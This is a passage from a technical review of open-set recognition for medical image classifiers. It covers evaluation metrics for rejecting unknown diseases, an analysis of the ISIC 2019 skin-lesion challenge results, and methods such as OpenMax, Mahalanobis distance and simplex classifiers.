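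*GHOST* adds a measure called F@C95, the false acceptance rate at the threshold where the correct classification rate is 95% of closed-set accuracy. For the ten cases, 95% of 80% is 76%, so the system must keep all four correctly labelled known cases, and F@C95 is 60%. If the classifier had mislabelled the known case at 0.40 instead of the one at 0.70, the threshold could rise to 0.70, because rejecting a mislabelled case does not lower the correct classification rate. F@C95 would then drop to 20%, while AUROC and FPR95 would not change.

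The part of the curve that matters most in medicine, where few unknown cases get through, is sometimes missing. According to *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), some methods give so many images a score of 1 that no threshold can produce a low false acceptance rate. Rounding can cause part of the problem. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of a network's high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the system could no longer rank those images. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 86% to 95% for telling the same network's correct labels from its wrong ones.

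### Counting "unknown" as one more class

The correct classification rate can also be misleading when some diseases have many more test images than others. Rejecting every case of a rare cancer would barely lower the rate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of cases the system gets right in each class, with "unknown" as an extra class. The organisers of the 2019 skin contest ranked entries on a score of this type.

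Suppose the five known cases come from five different diseases. At a threshold of 0.65, the system gets 100% on three of these diseases, 0% on two and 80% on "unknown", for a balanced accuracy of 63%. If it never rejected anything, it would get 100% on four diseases, 0% on one and 0% on "unknown", for a balanced accuracy of 67%. Rejection therefore lowers balanced accuracy, even though it raises the number of cases the system gets right from four to seven. The unknown cases make up half of the test set but count for only one sixth of the score, and with eight known diseases they would count for one ninth.

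van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, use a different measure, operational open-set accuracy, which weights known and unknown cases equally at one chosen threshold. For the ten cases, it is 70% with a threshold of 0.65 and 40% without rejection. They note that it is harder to interpret than plain accuracy or AUROC, so they report all of these together. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it suits a clinic only if unknown cases matter as much in total as known ones.

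Other studies use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's answers for a class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's cases that the system finds). *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* criticises macro-F1 as counter-intuitive for open-set tasks. It also reports that some researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test set itself, which is impossible for patients whose diagnoses are still unknown.

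### Openness

Openness describes the test and not the system. Naranjo-Alcazar, Perez-Castanos and colleagues (2020), in *Open Set Audio Classification Using Autoencoders Trained on Few Data*, use it to vary the difficulty of a task in which a program must recognise household alarms and reject other sounds. If T_TR is the number of classes in training, including any outlier classes that the system learns to reject, and T_TE is the number in testing, then

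O* = 1 − √[2T_TR / (T_TR + T_TE)]

Openness is 0 when the numbers of training and test classes are equal, and it approaches 1 as the number of new classes grows. For a classifier trained on 26 skin conditions and tested on those plus 65 others, openness is 1 − √(52/117), or 0.33.

The openness formula counts classes, so it doesn't depend on how many unknown patients there are or how closely their diseases resemble the known ones. Suppose the classifier in the ten-case example has eight labels and the test covers all of them. If the five unknown patients all have the same disease, openness is 0.03. If they have five different diseases, it is 0.13, even though every score and error is the same. One unknown that closely resembles a known class can be harder to reject than dozens that don't. For this reason, the harder ImageNet tests that van den Bergh and colleagues use have unknown classes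 that are more similar to the known ones.

### Risk, coverage and the share of unknowns

The false acceptance rate is the chance that the system will name a disease when the patient has an unknown one. A doctor reading a report needs to know the chance that a diagnosis the system has given is wrong, which researchers call the risk. Coverage is the share of all cases in which the system names a disease. At a threshold of 0.65, the system names a disease in five of the ten cases, so coverage is 50%. Two of those five diagnoses are wrong, so the risk is 40%.

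As the threshold falls, coverage rises, and risk usually rises with it. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The average risk over the ten possible levels of coverage is 0.37, which approximates the area under the curve (AURC). Lower AURC values are better.

Unlike the earlier rates, risk depends on how common unknown diseases are. The next table keeps the threshold at 0.65 and applies the same error rates to 1,000 patients.

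| Patients with unknown diseases | Labels given | Labels given to unknown cases | Ordinary errors | Share of labels given to unknown cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 10 | 190 | 1.3% | 26% |
| 20% | 680 | 40 | 160 | 5.9% | 29% |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 40 | 50% | 63% |

The false acceptance rate and the rate of ordinary errors among known cases are both 20% in every row. But the share of the system's labels given to unknown cases rises from about one in 77 to one in two. A benchmark in which half the images are unknown will overstate this share for a clinic where unknown diseases are rare.

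The same effect can distort comparisons between benchmarks. Jaeger and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 kinds of object, and tested its softmax probabilities on two sets of unknowns. AURC was 0.312 for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 0.533 for pictures of house numbers. At least part of this difference comes from the number of unknowns, since there were 26,032 house numbers and only 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The higher AURC therefore does not by itself show that house numbers, which look much less like the training images, are harder to reject.

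### Setting a threshold without real unknowns

Developers can set a threshold using only known cases, for example by choosing one that accepts 95% of the validation images. This controls the false rejection rate but does not limit the false acceptance rate.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: the overall strength of the network's outputs, how close the image is to a boundary between classes, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. It measures the normal range of each signal on known validation images and gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for a new image. The method needs no unknown images, but it assumes that the validation images represent the known cases the system will be used on.

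Another approach is to limit the risk. Jaeger and colleagues tested an algorithm that takes a maximum error rate, here 15%, and finds the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the probability of exceeding that rate small. The limit held on new images similar to the validation set, but the error rate eventually exceeded it when they corrupted the test images increasingly heavily. They changed the image quality, not the classes, but unknown diseases would undermine the guarantee in the same way because the validation set contains none.

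Developers can also collect proxy unknowns, which are images from classes outside the training set that stand in for the diseases they can't anticipate. A threshold chosen using these images suits their classes but may not suit others. Suppose the developers of the ten-case system had found only the two unknowns that scored 0.30 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.35 would reject both and keep every known case, so the system would make no errors on the cases they had, but it would accept the other three unknowns.

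Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this kind in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They took a network trained on CIFAR-100, tuned its thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknowns, and then tested it with handwritten digits instead. The F1 score here combines the share of accepted images that are labeled correctly with the share of known images that are accepted and labeled correctly. The network scored 26.0, but would have scored 31.9 with the best possible thresholds for the digits. The tuned thresholds were too strict for the digits. A threshold that is too lenient would be more dangerous in medicine, and developers could end up with one if an unlisted disease looks more like the known ones than their proxies did.

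Tuning and test sets can share the same unknown classes even when they share no images. In *PEOS-Net*, Jansi and Kavitha (2026) trained a classifier on eight classes of tomato leaf and used two other leaf diseases as unknowns. They chose the threshold on 1,000 images of these two diseases and tested it on 1,000 different images of the same two. The results therefore can't show how well the threshold would work on a third disease.

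Proxies can also mislead researchers comparing methods. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that methods trained with examples of unknown classes could do very well on small benchmarks but do worse than a simple baseline on large ones, where the training unknowns looked more like the known classes.

Even with perfectly representative unknowns, the best threshold would depend on how common unknown diseases were. With the penalties that Roy and colleagues chose (1 for any wrong label and 0.5 for a false rejection), the best threshold for the ten-case system is between 0.70 and 0.80 if fewer than a third of patients have unknown diseases, and between 0.85 and 0.90 if more than a third do. A threshold of 0.65 is never best under these penalties, because it accepts the ordinary error at 0.70 without gaining any correct diagnoses.

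### Should unknowns have their own score?

Researchers disagree about whether to measure errors on unknown classes separately or together with every other wrong label. Jaeger and colleagues argue for a joint score and recommend AURC as the main measure, because it counts every accepted wrong label, whatever the cause. The stated aim of most papers on rejection is to stop a classifier from failing silently, and a confident ordinary error is as much a silent failure as a false acceptance. Yet the usual OOD detection tests give a system credit for keeping every known case, including those it has mislabelled.

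They also point out that some rejection methods change the classifier itself, and so change which errors there are to detect. One method, ConfidNet, trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right. On CIFAR-100, it detected its classifier's errors better than a rival that averages several slightly different predictions, but the averaging also made the rival's classifier more accurate. AURC reflects both error detection and accuracy, and the rival scored better on it, at 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073.

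When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods on six image collections, none beat simple softmax probabilities across the full range of failures. Specialised OOD methods did best on far unknowns, but most of their advantage disappeared on near unknowns. Judging a method by one kind of test can therefore mislead, but the study provides little evidence about unknown diseases because its only medical collection, of microscope images of tissue, had no unknown classes.

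Jaeger and colleagues, who make the strongest argument for joint scoring, still partly separate the two kinds of error when they test new classes. They remove the known cases that the classifier mislabelled, because penalising a method for missing these would blur the result for the new classes.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) kept joint scoring but showed that AURC gives too much weight to errors with high scores. Risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted cases, so an error counts heavily when few other cases have been accepted. Their "generalized risk" divides by the number of all cases instead. At a threshold of 0.65, the ten cases have a risk of 2/5 and a generalized risk of 2/10. The unknown case at 0.85 accounts for about 39% of the area under the original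 risk curve and 31% of the area under the new one.

The change altered the ranking of methods on five of the six collections Traub and colleagues tested. The new measure can also use penalties other than 0 and 1, so a hospital could count a missed cancer more heavily. They recommend it for comparing methods in general, but still consider the ordinary risk at a fixed threshold useful for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong.

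Li, Sha and colleagues also favour joint evaluation, but they object to using one score to judge both whether the class is known and whether the label is right. Their system uses a separate score for each, with its own threshold, and accepts a label only if one score suggests that the class is known and the other suggests that the label is right. On CIFAR-100, using softmax probability for both gave an F1 of 67.4 with near unknowns and 57.0 with far ones. Adding the best of the other scores raised these to 67.7 and 59.2. The gain is only 0.3 points for near unknowns, which are the ones most like an unlisted disease. It may also be overstated, since the reported F1 is the best that any pair of thresholds can reach on the test set.

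The case for separate scoring is stronger when the question is how much harm errors do. Joint scores normally count an accepted unknown and a mislabelled known case equally, as both Jaeger's AURC and Li and Sha's measures do. This assumes that the two errors are equally harmful. If one system's five accepted labels include two false acceptances and another's include two ordinary errors, both have a risk of 40%, and that figure doesn't show which system would do more harm.

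A hospital that knows a system's separate rates of false acceptance, false rejection and ordinary error at a given threshold can combine them using its own penalties and its own share of unknown patients. It can't recover the three rates from a joint score.

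## The 2019 skin-lesion challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) designed its 2019 contest partly to test whether skin classifiers could detect conditions they had not been trained on. The results describe algorithms from 2019, not current systems. But they include error rates for each diagnosis, so readers can compare false acceptances with ordinary errors that the same algorithms made on the same test.

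### How the contest worked

ISIC gave contestants 25,331 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying lens that cuts reflections from the skin. The images came from clinics in Vienna and Barcelona, and each showed one of eight diagnoses. The test set had 8,238 other images, including some from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. Of the test images, 2,047 showed a condition outside the eight, and the correct answer for these was a ninth option, "none of the others". Contestants knew the test would include such images but received no examples of them.

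Combalia and colleagues took the true diagnoses of malignant and biopsied lesions from pathology results. For benign lesions without a biopsy, they relied on unanimous agreement among at least three experts, monitoring over time, or a specialised form of microscopy.

Sixty-four teams entered 129 algorithms that used only the images. Sixteen of these teams also entered 40 algorithms in a second task, where the algorithms could also use the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. The winning algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 63.6% across the nine categories.

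### How many unknown images were recognised

Combalia and colleagues report several figures for the unknown images because the figures are for different groups of algorithms. The last three rows cover only the images that dermatologists also classified.

| Who classified the images | Unknown images recognised |
|---|---|
| Median of all submissions | 1% |
| Contest winner | 1.6% |
| Average of the 25 best algorithms | 11% |
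| All algorithms, dermatologists' images | 6% |
| Top three algorithms, dermatologists' images | 1% |
| 18 dermatologists | 26% |

For comparison, the median submission correctly classified 84% of moles and 65% of melanomas. Even for actinic keratosis, the known class it did worst on, it got 30% right.

Combalia and colleagues are a little harsh in describing the 11% as similar to random chance, on the grounds that there were nine possible answers. The algorithms had some ability to recognise unfamiliar conditions, although they rarely used the label "unknown". Random guessing would also have labelled 11% of the known images "unknown", while the paper's figures imply that the 25 best algorithms did this to only about 3%. When one of these algorithms labelled an image "unknown", it was right slightly more than half the time, although unknowns made up only a quarter of the images.

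The 18 dermatologists had each used dermoscopy regularly for at least two years. They first practised on 90 of the training images, which included no unknown conditions, and then sorted test images, in batches of 30, into the same nine categories. The organisers aimed to put five unknowns in each batch but did not tell them the mix. The dermatologists gave 2,460 ratings on 1,269 images in total.

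The experts' 26% was far better than the algorithms' 6%, but they still missed about three unknown images in four. On the known diagnoses, the top three algorithms often did better than the experts, scoring 91% against 70% on basal cell carcinoma, for example. The best algorithm also classified more images correctly overall, about 19 per batch of 30 against 15.7 for the dermatologists. An algorithm can therefore beat doctors on a test that includes unknown conditions while recognising almost none of those conditions as unknown.

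The article does not report which labels the dermatologists gave to the other 74% of the unknown images. They would have ordered few needless biopsies if they mostly chose "mole" or "benign keratosis", but many if they made the algorithms' mistake and mostly chose "basal cell carcinoma".

### False alarms and missed cancers

The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of the unknown images as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The unknown class contained no cancers, so all of these labels were false alarms. The same algorithms also raised false alarms about known lesions, and Combalia and colleagues give the rate for each diagnosis. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik, 2026) gives the number of test images in each known class, so the rates can be combined.

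| Condition | Test images | Labelled as a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 2,495 | 12% |
| Dermatofibroma | 91 | 13% |
| Benign keratosis | 660 | 22% |
| Vascular lesion | 104 | 28% |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 374 | 25% |
| All known non-cancers | 3,724 | 15% |
| Unknown conditions | 2,047 | 47% |

An unknown condition was thus about three times as likely as a known non-cancerous lesion to cause a false alarm. Leaving out actinic keratosis, which can turn into cancer, lowers the false-alarm rate for known lesions only slightly, to 14%.

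Part of this gap arises because all the unknown images were in the Barcelona part of the test, which was harder than the Vienna part. Among the Barcelona images alone, the algorithms labelled about 16% of moles and 27% of benign keratoses as cancers. Those rates are higher than in the table, but still well below 47%.

False alarms are only half of the comparison, because ordinary errors can also miss a cancer. On average, the 25 algorithms gave 23% of melanomas, 20% of squamous cell carcinomas and 11% of basal cell carcinomas the label of a known non-cancer. Multiplying each rate by the number of images gives rough totals for an average algorithm in this group:

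| | Ordinary errors | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels | 1,490 | 1,820 |
| Non-cancer labelled as a cancer | 570 | 960 |
| Cancer labelled as a non-cancer | 450 | 0 |

The remaining errors are confusions between two cancers or between two harmless conditions. They could still lead to the wrong treatment, but this comparison does not include them.

Suppose a needless biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm. The false acceptances then do 960 units of harm in total. The ordinary errors do 1,020 units if a missed cancer also counts as 1, and 5,070 if it counts as 10. The ordinary errors are also worse on average, at 0.68 units per error in the first case and 3.4 in the second, compared with 0.53 for the false acceptances.

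On this test, unknown conditions produced most of the false alarms, but ordinary errors probably did more harm. About a quarter of the missed cancers were labeled actinic keratosis, and a doctor who saw that label might well examine or treat the lesion anyway. Even if those cases don't count as missed, ordinary errors still do more harm as long as a missed cancer is at least 1.2 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

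The balance depends heavily on what the unknown class contained. The test set had no cancers outside the listed classes, so a false acceptance could never mean a missed cancer. Adding a few hundred images of Merkel cell carcinoma or other rare cancers could have changed the balance considerably.

### What the scoring rewarded

ISIC ranked the entries and awarded its cash prizes on balanced accuracy alone. A system that never predicted "unknown" could score up to 8/9, or 88.9%, by classifying every known image correctly. Unknowns made up 24.8% of the images but only 11.1% of the score. Under plain accuracy, the same system's maximum would have been 75.2%.

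The ninth category was still worth some effort. Recognising another 26% of the unknown images would have added 2.9 percentage points to any team's score, provided it lost nothing elsewhere. The winner beat the second-placed team by the same margin.

The difficulty was recognising unknown images without losing accuracy in the other categories. Each correct answer in a category with *n* images adds 1/(9*n*) to balanced accuracy. There were 2,047 unknown images and 91 dermatofibromas, so rejecting one dermatofibroma that would otherwise have been labelled correctly cancelled the gain from recognising about 22 unknowns. For an image with probability *p* of belonging to a category, the expected gain from choosing that category is *p*/(9*n*).

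Suppose an image has a 95% chance of showing an unknown condition and a 5% chance of showing a dermatofibroma. The best answer for the contest score is "dermatofibroma", because 0.05/91 is larger than 0.95/2,047. In a clinic, that answer would almost always be wrong. Contestants didn't know the test counts, but the training images made it obvious which diagnoses were rare. Answering "unknown" was much less risky for an image that might be a common mole, because missing one mole lowered the score slightly less than identifying one unknown raised it.

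Earlier ISIC contests had concentrated on whether to take a biopsy. In 2019 the organisers chose this score because they wanted to reward specific diagnoses, which they considered closer to how a dermatologist's performance is judged. But the score penalised labelling psoriasis as a mole as heavily as labelling it as a carcinoma. A score based on the decision to biopsy would have penalised only the carcinoma label.

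The unknown class explains only part of the low scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) attributes the fall in the winning score from 88.5% in 2018 to 63.6% in 2019 to the addition of squamous cell carcinoma and the unknown class. Since the 2019 winner recognised 1.6% of the unknowns, its average over the eight known diagnoses must have been about 71.4%. Excluding the unknown class thus recovers about 8 of the 25 points.

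Harder images probably explain much of the rest. The median submission had a balanced accuracy of 68% on the Vienna images, but 49% on the known diagnoses in the Barcelona images. Including the unknown class lowered the Barcelona figure to 42%.

### How the leading teams handled unknowns

The winning team tried to build a substitute for the missing class. In *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) describe collecting 353 web images of healthy skin, warts, cysts, angiomas and other harmless variations. They trained their networks to treat these as a ninth class, hoping the networks would assign anything unfamiliar to it.

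The substitute was a poor match for the real unknowns, which were mainly inflammatory diseases and scars. Angiomas are also vascular lesions, so part of the ninth class overlapped with a known one. Gessert and colleagues could not check any of this before the contest ended. They didn't know whether their web images resembled the real unknown class, so they left the images out of their internal tests and measured accuracy only on the eight known diagnoses.

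By that measure, adding the ninth class slightly lowered performance and showed no benefit. One of their smaller networks averaged 66.7% on the known diagnoses when trained with eight classes and 65.8% when trained with nine. Their full system, which combined many networks, averaged 72.5% in internal tests, close to the 71.4% implied by its official score. Nearly all of the drop from its internal result to its contest result therefore came from the unknown class.

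The winning system's score for the ninth class still separated unknown from known images with an AUROC of 0.775, well above chance. Yet the system almost never chose that class, because a known class usually scored higher, even when the ninth-class score was unusually high by the standard of known images. A lower threshold for answering "unknown" would have caught more unknown images, but the team had no real unknowns on which to set one.

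Adding patient information made the networks even worse at recognising the unknown class. The web images came without the patient's age, sex or lesion location, and the networks apparently learned to associate missing information with that class. Gessert and colleagues had foreseen this and randomly hid 10% of the information about the other training cases, but that was too little to prevent it. In the second task, the AUROC for the unknown class fell to 0.612 and the reported share of unknowns recognised fell to zero.

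Other teams tried to reject images without collecting images for a substitute class. Pacheco, Ali and Trappenberg (2019), in *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy*, used the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many diagnoses and low when one diagnosis dominates. This method, like a threshold on the top probability, misses unknown conditions that the classifier labels with confidence. Some contestants used eight-class models that could leave an image unclassified.

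The ISIC leaderboard suggests that many teams took the problem seriously. The title of the third-placed entry mentions a threshold for out-of-distribution images, and the title of the fourth mentions a hierarchical method for selecting outliers. The eighth compared images with the centre of each known class, and the twelfth used anomaly detection. These four scored between 53% and 59%. The ranking cannot show which method rejected unknowns best, because a team's position depended mostly on the other eight categories.

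### Limits of the study

The unknown class was a mixture of five groups, and the false alarm rate varied a lot between them. For the 25 best algorithms, Combalia and colleagues' figures give these shares:

| Unknown condition | Labelled as a cancer | Most common cancer label |
|---|---|---|
| Scar | 57% | Basal cell carcinoma (44%) |
| Normal variant, such as excess pigment | 53% | Melanoma (31%) |
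| Inflammatory disease | 48% | Basal cell carcinoma (36%) |
| Benign growth | 39% | Basal cell carcinoma (28%) |
| Infectious disease | 30% | Basal cell carcinoma (12%) |

The overall figure of 47.1% therefore depends partly on the mix of cases. A clinic that saw more infections and fewer scars would probably get a lower rate from the same algorithms. Some of these mistakes would also be easy to catch in person, because a patient usually knows that a mark is an old scar, information that an algorithm given only the image lacks.

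The share of unknowns was also a design choice. The images came from the archives of skin cancer clinics, so they don't show how often a classifier in a general practice would encounter an unlisted condition. Judging by the clinics' locations, few of the patients had dark skin, but nobody recorded skin tone.

The study also did not observe any biopsies. Combalia and colleagues write that 47% of the benign unknown lesions might have been biopsied if doctors had based the decision on the algorithm's label. In practice a doctor can examine the patient and overrule the label, so the number of needless biopsies would depend on how often doctors follow wrong advice. The dermatologists in the study classified still images on a website and did not see the algorithms' answers, so the study cannot show how doctors and algorithms would perform together.

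Combalia and colleagues also warn that algorithms need to recognize unfamiliar images better to avoid missing melanomas. This is a reasonable concern about deployment, but the challenge's unknown images can't provide evidence for it, because melanoma was a known class. The algorithms most often mistook the melanomas they missed for moles.

### Later work with the same images

ISIC kept the test open after the contest, and researchers continued to submit entries. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (Steppan and Hanke, 2021) describes one of these later entries. The project's code page, *lesion analysis*, reports a balanced accuracy of 63.4% for the entry, almost exactly the winner's score. That figure alone doesn't show how much the unknown class contributed to it.

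Because the test labels were secret at the time and an automatic system did the scoring, some researchers made their own unknowns from the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) removed dermatofibromas and vascular lesions from training and used them as the unknown diseases, because these two classes had the fewest images. Neither resembles the scars and inflammatory diseases in the official test, so success at rejecting them may be weak evidence that a model can reject psoriasis.

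By 2026 researchers could score the official test images themselves. Alptekin and colleagues did so, but first removed all 2,047 unknown images because they had designed their system for the eight known diagnoses. Another recent system in their comparison was tested on the same 6,191 remaining images. Their own system reached a balanced accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 63.6% for the 2019 winner. They conclude that it performs at least as well as the winner, but warn that the different test sets rule out a definite ranking.

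Removing the unknown images made the 2026 system's result look slightly better than the 2019 winner's, when it was weaker. The winner's 63.6% includes its near-zero result on the unknown class, and on the eight known diagnoses alone it averaged about 71.4%. If the 2026 system had faced all nine categories and recognised no unknowns, its score would have been 65.0% × 8/9, or 57.8%, level with fourth place in 2019.

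A second 2026 paper, *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, kept the unknown images. Its system labels an image "unknown" whenever the top probability is below 0.6, and it labelled 70.2% of all 8,238 images correctly. To reach that figure without recognising any unknowns, it would have needed to get 93% of the known images right, compared with about 76% at best for Alptekin and colleagues. Taken at face value, the result implies that the system recognised a large share of the unknowns, perhaps half or more.

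However, a version of the same system labelled only 48.5% of a separate set of images correctly, even though that set contained no unknowns and should have been easier. The paper attributes the difference to the mix of classes and how the data were divided, which seems a weak explanation for a gap of more than 20 points.

The paper also reports a "macro balanced accuracy" of 75.4%, which is not comparable with the contest's measure. For each class, this metric averages the percentage of the class's images that the system identifies and the percentage of other images that the system correctly excludes. A system that never labels an image "unknown" therefore scores 50% on the unknown class, because it identifies 0% of the unknown images but excludes 100% of the others.

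Neither 2026 paper gives the share of the 2,047 unknown images that its system recognised. The clearest published figures for this test set are still those from 2019, when the 25 best algorithms recognised an average of 11% and the winner recognised 1.6%.

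## Experiments with training on known diseases only

Validation images of known diseases can't reveal false acceptances, so researchers simulate unknown diseases by keeping every image of some classes in a labelled collection out of training. They train the classifier on the remaining classes, then test it on a mix of new images from those classes and images from the classes they left out.

*Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (Liu, Xu and Zhang, 2023) sets up two such tests that later studies reuse. The first uses BloodMNIST, which contains 17,092 microscope images of eight types of blood cell. Liu and colleagues ran it with five random selections of four types as the known classes, because the result depends on which classes are missing. The second uses OCTMNIST, which contains 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina in four classes, one healthy and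 three diseased. They ran this test three times and always kept the healthy class among the known ones, since no real developer would leave it out.

### How the methods score an image

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Most studies use it as a baseline because it needs no extra training. Softmax discards the overall level of the class scores, but the energy score keeps it by taking the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log[exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₈)]. For the two images in the earlier example with a top probability of 0.89, this logarithm is 5.1 for the stronger match and −4.9 for the weaker one, so a threshold of 0 would reject only the weaker match.

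OpenMax, the method that Bendale and Boult proposed, adds the missing "unknown" answer to a classifier that has already finished training. It works in four steps:

1. For each known class, average the lists of scores of the training images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. For a new image at distance *d*, the curve gives *w* = 1 − exp[−((*d* − τ)/λ)^κ], where τ, λ and κ are the fitted position, scale and shape. The value *w* is near 0 for a typical member of the class and near 1 for an image much further out.
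3. Multiply the new image's score for its top class by 1 − *w*, and give the amount removed to a new class, "unknown". The full method also reduces the next few scores, by less.
4. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one.

Suppose an image scores 5 for basal cell carcinoma and 1 for each of the other seven diagnoses, but lies so far from the average carcinoma that *w* is 0.8. OpenMax cuts the carcinoma score to 1 and gives "unknown" a score of 4. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.72, so the system rejects the image. If *w* were 0.2, carcinoma would score 4 and "unknown" 1, so the system would diagnose carcinoma with a probability of 0.72.

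Other distance scores use the features that the network computes before its last layer. The Mahalanobis distance from an image with features *x* to a class with average features μ is

*D* = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image 4 units from the class average on the first feature has a distance of 4, but an image 4 units away on the second has a distance of only 1, because differences of that size are common on that feature. The system rejects an image if its nearest class is too far away. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to, say, the 50th closest training image, which avoids assumptions about the shape of a class.

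Prototype classifiers also use distance during training. Each known class has a centre, or prototype, and training pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its class. An image gets the label of the nearest centre, and its distance from that centre is the rejection score. Yu and Shi point out that pushing an unknown image away from one class may push it towards another. Their method therefore spaces the known classes around a sphere and keeps them out of the middle. A second network generates images that resemble the known ones without clearly belonging to any class, and training pulls the features of these images into the middle.

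### Simplex classifiers

A simplex classifier fixes the centres in advance, at equal distances from one another. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. In general, *C* classes need at least *C* − 1 features. Aditya and colleagues add a term to the training that makes the network reduce the ratio

*U* = distance to the nearest centre / average distance to the other centres

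If the triangle has sides of 10 units, an image at the center is equally far from all three corners, so *U* is 1. An image 2 units from one corner, toward the center, is about 8.3 units from the other two, so *U* is 0.24.

Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, analysed what happens if a system accepts only images with *U* below a threshold θ. Suppose the nearest centre is at distance *r* and the other centres are at an average distance *A* from it. The image's average distance to the others can't exceed *r* + *A*, so *U* is at least *r*/(*r* + *A*). Every accepted image must therefore satisfy

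*r* ≤ θ*A*/(1 − θ)

With sides of 10 and a threshold of 0.2, the system accepts only images whose features lie within 2.5 units of a centre. An ordinary classifier has no such limit, since its regions extend indefinitely. But the limit applies only to features, so if the network computes nearly the same features for psoriasis as for carcinoma, the psoriasis will still land close to the carcinoma centre.

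Sharma and Mourya also prove that false acceptances become exponentially rarer as the number of features grows, if unknown images are spread evenly in all directions. In a simulation with four known classes and a threshold of 0.2, the system accepted 10% of unknowns with three features, 0.9% with five and none of 5,000 with eight. Real unknowns probably aren't spread evenly, because a network tends to place an unfamiliar cell near the familiar type it resembles. On BloodMNIST, also with four known classes and eight features, the ratio had an AUROC of only 72% in one of their networks.

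### Four methods on three kinds of medical image

In 2021 Ge and Wang published an early broad test of these ideas in medicine. They compared OpenMax with three other methods:

- ODIN divides the scores by a large constant before softmax and makes small changes to the pixels, which tends to widen the gap between known and unknown images.
- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities.
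- OLTR (open long-tailed recognition) compares an image's features with the centre of each class and uses a memory of those centres to improve the features of rare classes.

They tested close-up skin images, chest X-rays with 14 disease labels and photographs of the retina with 17. For each kind, they hid three different numbers of diseases: 1, 2 or 3 for skin, 4, 6 or 8 for X-rays, and 2, 5 or 9 for the retina. They also tested the same classifiers on images from the other two medical fields and on everyday photographs. Averaging each method's AUROC over the three settings gives this table:

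| Classifier and method | Untrained disease, same kind of image | Other medical images | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skin** | | | |
| OpenMax | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| ODIN | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| OLTR | 68% | 85% | 80% |
| MC dropout | 58% | 68% | 47% |
| **Chest X-ray** | | | |
| OpenMax | 58% | 20% | 19% |
| ODIN | 57% | 22% | 20% |
| OLTR | 53% | 73% | 70% |
| MC dropout | 57% | 57% | 54% |
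| **Retina** | | | |
| OpenMax | 70% | 81% | 67% |
| ODIN | 65% | 79% | 69% |
| OLTR | 52% | 68% | 66% |
| MC dropout | 66% | 78% | 77% |

The first column matters most for unlisted diseases, and its results are poor. On everyday photographs with two hidden classes, OpenMax had an AUROC of 97%. Its best medical result was 85%, with one hidden skin disease, but it still accepted 67% of the unknown images at the threshold that kept 95% of the known ones. On X-rays with hidden diseases, every method accepted 88% to 95% of the unknowns at that threshold, compared with the 95% expected if images were rejected at random.

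In the other two columns of X-ray results, an AUROC of 20% means that the system usually rated a skin image, retinal photograph or picture of an everyday object as more similar to a known chest disease than it did a real chest X-ray. Ge and Wang suggest that the network did not use colour because colour doesn't help to distinguish lung diseases. In practice, a separate check could fairly easily prevent this failure by confirming that an image is an X-ray before it reaches the classifier, but no comparable check exists for an unfamiliar lung disease.

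Poor labels may explain some of the X-ray results. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody checked them against the images. Some images that counted as known may therefore have shown a hidden disease, and some that counted as unknown may not have.

Ge and Wang recommend OLTR as the most suitable method for medical use, partly because it is fast and its probabilities are fairly reliable. But their results favor other methods for unlisted diseases, since OLTR was the worst of the four on retinal and chest diseases and well behind OpenMax and ODIN on skin diseases. Speed also matters less than they imply, because even MC dropout, the slowest method, took only about two seconds per image.

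The true performance may be worse than these figures. Ge and Wang tuned each method to minimise false acceptances on validation images, which had to include some images of unknown diseases. They had split the images of every condition into training, validation and test sets, so they probably tuned the methods on the same unknown diseases that they tested them on.

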